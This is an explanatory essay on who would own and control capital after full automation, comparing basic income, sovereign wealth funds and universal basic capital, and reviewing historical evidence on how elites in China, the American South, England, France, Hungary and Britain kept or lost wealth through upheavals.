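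Governments would also have to decide what to do with the money. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens. For example, private investors might own all the capital at first, and the government might then redistribute a fifth of it or a fifth of the income from it.

| Policy | Who receives the fifth | Who controls the companies |
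|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income: a tax pays for regular cash payments | Citizens, as cash | The original investors keep every shareholder vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns a fifth of all shares | The state, which passes on the dividends | The state casts a fifth of the votes |
| Universal basic capital: citizens own a fifth of all shares | Citizens, as dividends | Citizens cast a fifth of the votes |

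Under a basic income, early wealth would still decide who controlled the companies. Citizens could influence those companies only by voting for politicians who taxed and regulated them. Some people fear that the payments wouldn't last once citizens had nothing to bargain with. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since every developed country already supports large groups who don't work, especially the elderly. But today's pensioners have working relatives who vote, whereas under full automation nobody's work would be necessary.

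A sovereign wealth fund would weaken the link between early wealth and control, because the state would have shareholder votes. The fund would also keep receiving dividends if a company moved abroad to avoid tax. A large fund could buy stakes in private companies that small investors can't invest in. But whoever controlled the state would control the fund's votes, so the fund would protect citizens only as long as they could remove their government.

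Universal basic capital would give the votes directly to citizens. If they could sell their shares, those who needed cash might sell to the rich, and control would return to the early owners. Governments could restrict sales to prevent that. Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version, in which each citizen could physically shut down some valuable piece of equipment. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly, but it would give people something like the power workers have when they strike.

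A single transfer of shares would not permanently settle who is rich. If the original investors' four fifths grew two percentage points a year faster than the citizens' fifth, the citizens would own only about 11 percent after 35 years. That could easily happen if citizens lived on their dividends while the investors reinvested theirs.

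## How far wealthy families and ruling groups have survived past upheavals

Most predictions about wealth after full automation assume that today's owners keep their property. Nobody can test this assumption yet, but governments have seized rich families' property before, and new industries have created fortunes larger than the old ones.

### The grandchildren of China's landlords

In the early 1950s, China's Communist government took land from families it classed as landlords or rich peasants and gave it to poorer ones. Many landlords died in the campaign. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, universities stopped normal admissions, and officials discriminated against landlords' descendants.

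NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* describes a study that compared the descendants of this old elite with other Chinese people. The economist Alberto Alesina and four colleagues conducted the study using archival records, censuses and household surveys. The elite's children earned 18 percent less than others of their generation, but the grandchildren earned about 16 percent more than their contemporaries and had about 11 percent more years of schooling.

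The grandchildren of China's pre-revolution elite inherited little property. Alesina and his colleagues found that they were more likely than others to think hard work leads to success, and less opposed to inequality. Their family networks had also survived. But these advantages helped them only after China brought back competitive university entrance exams in 1977 and began to allow private business.

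Earning 16 percent more also doesn't make someone part of a ruling class. A few descendants became very rich, such as Guangyu Huang, a landlord's grandson who collected trash as a child and later founded a large electronics retailer. The surveys leave out families who died or fled, so they may overstate how well the old elite survived.

### Slaveholding families after the American Civil War

Just before the Civil War, about half of all wealth in the American South consisted of enslaved people. Emancipation wiped out that wealth, almost always without compensation to the owners. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) linked census records to follow about 200,000 white household heads from 1860 to 1870 and 350,000 sons to 1900. They compared families that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved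 people.

The researchers had difficulty matching individual households to the list of slaveholders, so they relied mainly on surnames that were common among slaveholders in each county. Near the top of the wealth distribution, households with such surnames were about 15 percent poorer in 1870 than households without them that had previously been equally wealthy. The researchers estimate that 80 percent of the first group had owned slaves, compared with 40 percent of the second. If that 40-point difference produced the 15 percent gap, owning slaves reduced a family's 1870 wealth by about 38 percent.

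About half of all wealth in 1900 was inherited, so if money were all that fathers passed on, roughly half of the gap should have remained in the next generation. Instead, the published version of the study, by Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), concludes that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. (The census didn't ask about wealth in 1900, so the researchers estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived.)

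The researchers doubt that special business skill explains the recovery, because slaveholders' sons also recovered in cities, where the comparison families were often merchants or manufacturers. They think connections are a better explanation. The sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers had to guess a wife's background from her first name, age and state of birth. Historians also disagree about who led the South's new industries. One study found that more than 60 percent of North Carolina's textile mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families, but a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists traced about 80 percent to families that had not owned slaves.

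Former slaveholders also kept most of their land, because proposals to divide it among the people they had enslaved failed. Their recovery was much weaker when measured against equally wealthy Northerners. About a quarter of the fathers' losses relative to the North still showed in their sons' wealth in 1900. The families regained their rank in the South, but the South had become much poorer than the North.

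Land alone may not keep a family rich. The state of Georgia gave away land by lottery in 1832, and a study that Ager and colleagues cite found that the winners passed none of the extra wealth on to their children. The prizes were small compared with a planter's fortune, but the result supports the idea that slaveholders' sons inherited something besides money.

### What surnames show about long-run advantage

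Few countries have records that link parents to children over several centuries, so the economist Gregory Clark follows rare surnames instead. If a name is unusually common among the rich in 1860 and again in 2010, some advantage has probably lasted.

In *Intergenerational mobility in England, 1858-2012. Wealth, surnames, and social mobility*, Clark and the economist Neil Cummins used the wealth at death of 21,618 people with rare surnames to estimate that wealth persists at a rate of 0.70 to 0.75 per generation. At 0.72, a family with ten times the typical wealth would have about five times the typical wealth a generation later (10^0.72), and about 1.6 times after five generations. This decline is much slower than direct comparisons of parents and children suggest. Clark attributes the difference to luck, which partly determines one person's wealth but mostly averages out across everyone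 with the same surname.

In a later study, *The inheritance of social status*, Clark (2023) used the family trees of 422,374 people in England. He found that the similarity between relatives' status falls by about a fifth with each step through the family tree, and that this rate hardly changed between 1600 and 2022. The correlation between the values of relatives' houses is 0.34 for siblings, 0.21 for first cousins and 0.08 for fourth cousins. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences between people's house values, so an advantage can last for centuries and still be almost useless for predicting how rich a particular person will be.

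Clark says the pattern fits genetic inheritance combined with marriage between people of similar status, though he says this isn't proof. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalysed his data and showed that families pass on wealth in much the same pattern as genes. Across types of relatives, similarity in occupational status had a correlation of 0.91 with similarity in their fathers' wealth. They also found that Clark had counted many people repeatedly. In one case, 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins came from only 1,878 people. In the same data, the correlation between parents and children generally fell over time, which contradicts Clark's claim that social mobility hasn't changed.

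The sociologists Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan argue in *Estimating intergenerational mobility with grouped data* that surname averages mix individual advantages with those of whole groups. If a surname is common in one ethnic group, for example, discrimination against that group can keep the average income of people with that name low, even if individual families rise and fall. Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) add in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* that the results depend heavily on rare names, which may not represent the population. But they report that studies linking distant relatives directly have largely confirmed Clark's basic point, that comparing only parents and children understates how long advantages last.

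A family's status can survive the loss of its political power, as it did in Hungary under communism. *Social Mobility and Political Regimes* (Bukowski, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tracked surnames ending in "y", which are associated with the old nobility. The communist government nationalised most private property and tried to favour the working class, but between 1949 and 1989 status persisted at a rate of 0.6 to 0.8 per generation, the same as under the market economy that followed. People with these surnames remained over-represented among groups such as doctors and engineers, but the makeup of the political elite changed sharply when the regime changed.

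### What French nobles kept after the Revolution

French revolutionaries abolished nobles' feudal dues and confiscated the land of those who fled abroad. *Emigration during the French Revolution* finds that more than 100,000 supporters of the old regime left, and that local elites shrank dramatically in some departments but hardly changed in others.

*La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le département de l'Eure* (Bodinier, 1991) examines land sales in one department in Normandy. Before the Revolution, nobles there owned at least 125,000 hectares, between a fifth and a quarter of the land. Emigration affected between a third and half of noble families, but wives and children often stayed behind, partly to protect the family's property. In 1825, the restored monarchy compensated families for land the state had sold.

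Some nobles even gained from the Revolution. Ninety-four of them bought about 7,100 hectares of land confiscated from the Church and the Crown, roughly 16 percent of what the state sold. That added less than 6 percent to the nobles' original holdings, and a few rich buyers bought most of it. The middle class bought half of all the land the state sold. Bodinier concludes that the nobility came out of the Revolution weakened but not ruined.

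Parisian nobles regained much of their place among the richest after the French Revolution. Using estate tax returns from 1807 onwards, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal found in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy* that the aristocratic share of the largest fortunes rose during the first half of the nineteenth century. In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), Piketty estimates that nobles held about half of the top 0.1 percent of Paris estates before the Revolution, a quarter around 1810, and 40 to 45 percent under the monarchies of 1815 to 1848. By about 1900 their share had fallen to around 10 percent, well below its level just after the Revolution, because industrial and financial fortunes had grown much larger.

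### Britain's landowners during industrialisation

Britain's landowners faced no revolution, and they kept their leading position for about a century after industrialisation began in the late eighteenth century. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that more than half of the country's very wealthy men were landowners until about 1880. Industry had made many of them richer, because mining companies paid for the coal under their estates, railways bought their land, and growing cities needed it for houses.

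British landowners kept political office for about as long. They and their relatives held roughly three quarters of the seats in the House of Commons in the mid-1860s, but only a minority after the election of 1885. W. L. Guttsman's *The British Political Elite* (1963) classifies cabinet ministers by background.

| Period | Cabinet ministers | From the landed aristocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1830–1868 | 103 | 66% |
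| 1868–1886 | 49 | 55% |
| 1886–1916 | 101 | 49% |
| 1916–1935 | 108 | 23% |

British landowners' wealth declined mainly because railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. The price of wheat more than halved between the early 1870s and 1894, and farm rents fell. The extension of the vote and higher inheritance taxes weakened landowners further. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws, and in 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of its hereditary members.

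A family's fortunes depended on where its land was. The Grosvenors, the family of the Dukes of Westminster, acquired fields near London through a marriage in 1677. Those fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. Families with only wheat farms had to sell land or marry into newly rich families.

### New and inherited fortunes today

The list of the richest Americans changes quickly. Only 34 of the people on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest, published in 1982, were still on the list in 2014, according to a study by the investor Robert Arnott and two colleagues.

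Some of the people who dropped off the list had died, and many of the rest were still very rich. It took about $75 million to make the list in 1982 and $1.55 billion in 2014, so a fortune at the threshold had to grow by almost 10 percent a year to stay on it. A family whose $75 million grew by 5 percent a year would have had about $357 million by 2014, less than a quarter of what the list required.

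New fortunes have become more common among the richest Americans. The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of the *Forbes* 400 who were the first in their family to run their business rose from 40 percent in 1982 to 69 percent in 2011. The share who grew up wealthy fell from 60 to 32 percent. But the share who grew up poor stayed at about 20 percent, so most of the change came from people whose families had some money but weren't rich.

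The bank UBS counted 196 new self-made billionaires in 2025, with $387 billion between them, and 91 people who became billionaires by inheriting a total of $298 billion. If AI creates a group of very rich founders and then makes it impossible to start a successful company, the next generation of billionaires could consist almost entirely of those founders' heirs.

### Scheidel's argument about violence

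The people at the top can change without any fall in inequality. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from mass-mobilisation war, violent revolution, state collapse or deadly plagues.

Past upheavals reduced the wealth of elites in different ways. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, which left plenty of land but few people to farm it, so wages rose and rents fell. Communist revolutionaries confiscated property. When a state collapsed, the elite lost the government that had protected its wealth. The world wars destroyed property and led governments to tax the rich heavily. In Japan, the richest 1 percent received about 20 percent of reported income in 1938 and about 6 percent in 1945.

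Critics reply that violence is neither enough to reduce inequality nor always necessary. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that a plague in 1630, which killed perhaps a third of northern Italians, led to no lasting reduction in inequality. Rich families had by then arranged to pass on their estates undivided, so they didn't have to break up and sell land when many heirs died. In Caltech's *Two Hundred Years of Wealth and Inequality in Paris*, the economic historian Jean-Laurent Rosenthal says the Paris records show that the First World War made people poorer but did not change how wealth was distributed.

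Much of the twentieth-century fall in inequality also happened in peacetime. The richest 1 percent of Parisians held about 65 percent of the city's wealth before 1914, less than 50 percent just after the Second World War and less than 30 percent three decades later. The economist Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions. Sweden became much more equal although it stayed out of both world wars. Income inequality also fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s.

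Scheidel answers that war also made the peaceful reductions in inequality possible. Governments that had asked millions of people to fight found it easier to tax the rich, and even neutral Sweden prepared for war. He considers Latin America's improvement modest and fragile. Piketty and colleagues partly support him, since they think progressive taxes kept the rich from fully rebuilding their fortunes after 1945. But if taxes had such a large effect, governments could in principle reduce inequality without a war, and past cases can't prove that they never will.

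### How an elite can keep control after losing power

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) why a new political system may leave the economy largely unchanged. They distinguish formal power, which comes from laws and votes, from informal power, which comes from money, organisation or force. Citizens gain formal power when a country becomes democratic, but the elite can respond by investing more in lobbying, bribery or private armies.

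Suppose that controlling economic policy is worth $40 million to a landowning elite, and that its chance of keeping control is

chance = 1 − e^(−(elite's spending − citizens' voting power)/10)

with both quantities in millions of dollars. The chance is zero if the citizens' voting power is greater than the elite's spending. Without democracy, the citizens' voting power is zero. The elite keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected gain, which happens at $13.9 million and gives it a 75 percent chance of control.

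Now suppose democracy gives citizens voting power worth $5 million. The elite does best by spending $5 million more, or $18.9 million in total. This keeps its chance of control at 75 percent, so policy is as likely to favour the elite as before, although the elite is poorer.

This works only if the elite expects to gain more from control than it spends to keep it. If the vote is worth $20 million to citizens, the elite would have to spend $33.9 million for an expected gain of $30 million, so it gives up. A democracy with strong protections against bribery and violence can therefore produce a real change, while one with weak protections may leave the old elite in charge.

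Ager and colleagues think the South after the Civil War fits this model. Planters no longer owned their workers, but they lobbied for laws that punished Black people for being unemployed and stopped other employers from recruiting the planters' workers. They also used the Ku Klux Klan to terrorise Black people. But planters couldn't fully restore the old system. Freed people refused contracts and moved in search of better ones, and most planters had to give up supervised gang labour.

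The model assumes the elite still has money to spend after it loses formal power. Chinese landlords didn't, and neither they nor Hungary's nobles could buy back control of the state.

### Which advantages could survive advanced AI

Skills and schooling helped families in China recover because employers would pay for them. If AI could do the same work for less, an educated family that lost its property would have no obvious way to earn it back. The Chinese elite's grandchildren also benefited from believing in hard work, but that belief would lose its value under full automation. Teaching children to save could still help families that had something left to save.

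Connections might last longer, because some are useful for more than getting a job. Even if AI does the work of a clerk whom a friend might have hired, a friend who runs a private company could still let a family buy shares that the public can't, and an official could still protect the family's property. As long as people make those decisions, marriages and friendships within an elite could matter as much as they seem to have in the South.

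How well property preserves a family's wealth depends on the law and on the kind of asset. London landlords did far better than wheat farmers because the growing city needed their land, and owners of power plants or chip factories might benefit from AI in the same way. Today's rich can also spread their money over thousands of companies more easily than a nineteenth-century duke could sell his estate, so a new industry is less likely to leave all of them behind.

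Scheidel's forces might not reduce inequality as they did before. The Black Death raised wages by making workers scarce, whereas AI would add the equivalent of billions of workers and make land and energy scarce. Citizens gained a claim on the rich by serving in mass armies, and they wouldn't have that claim if machines did the fighting. A revolution or a state collapse could still destroy fortunes, but whoever controlled the AI afterwards might be harder to remove than any earlier elite.

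The speed of change could help or hurt today's rich. Britain's landowners had a century to move into coal, railways and city property before cheap grain arrived, yet many didn't. If AI changes the economy within a decade, families whose assets lose value would have far less time to switch. Voters and governments would also have less time to respond to the families whose assets gain value.
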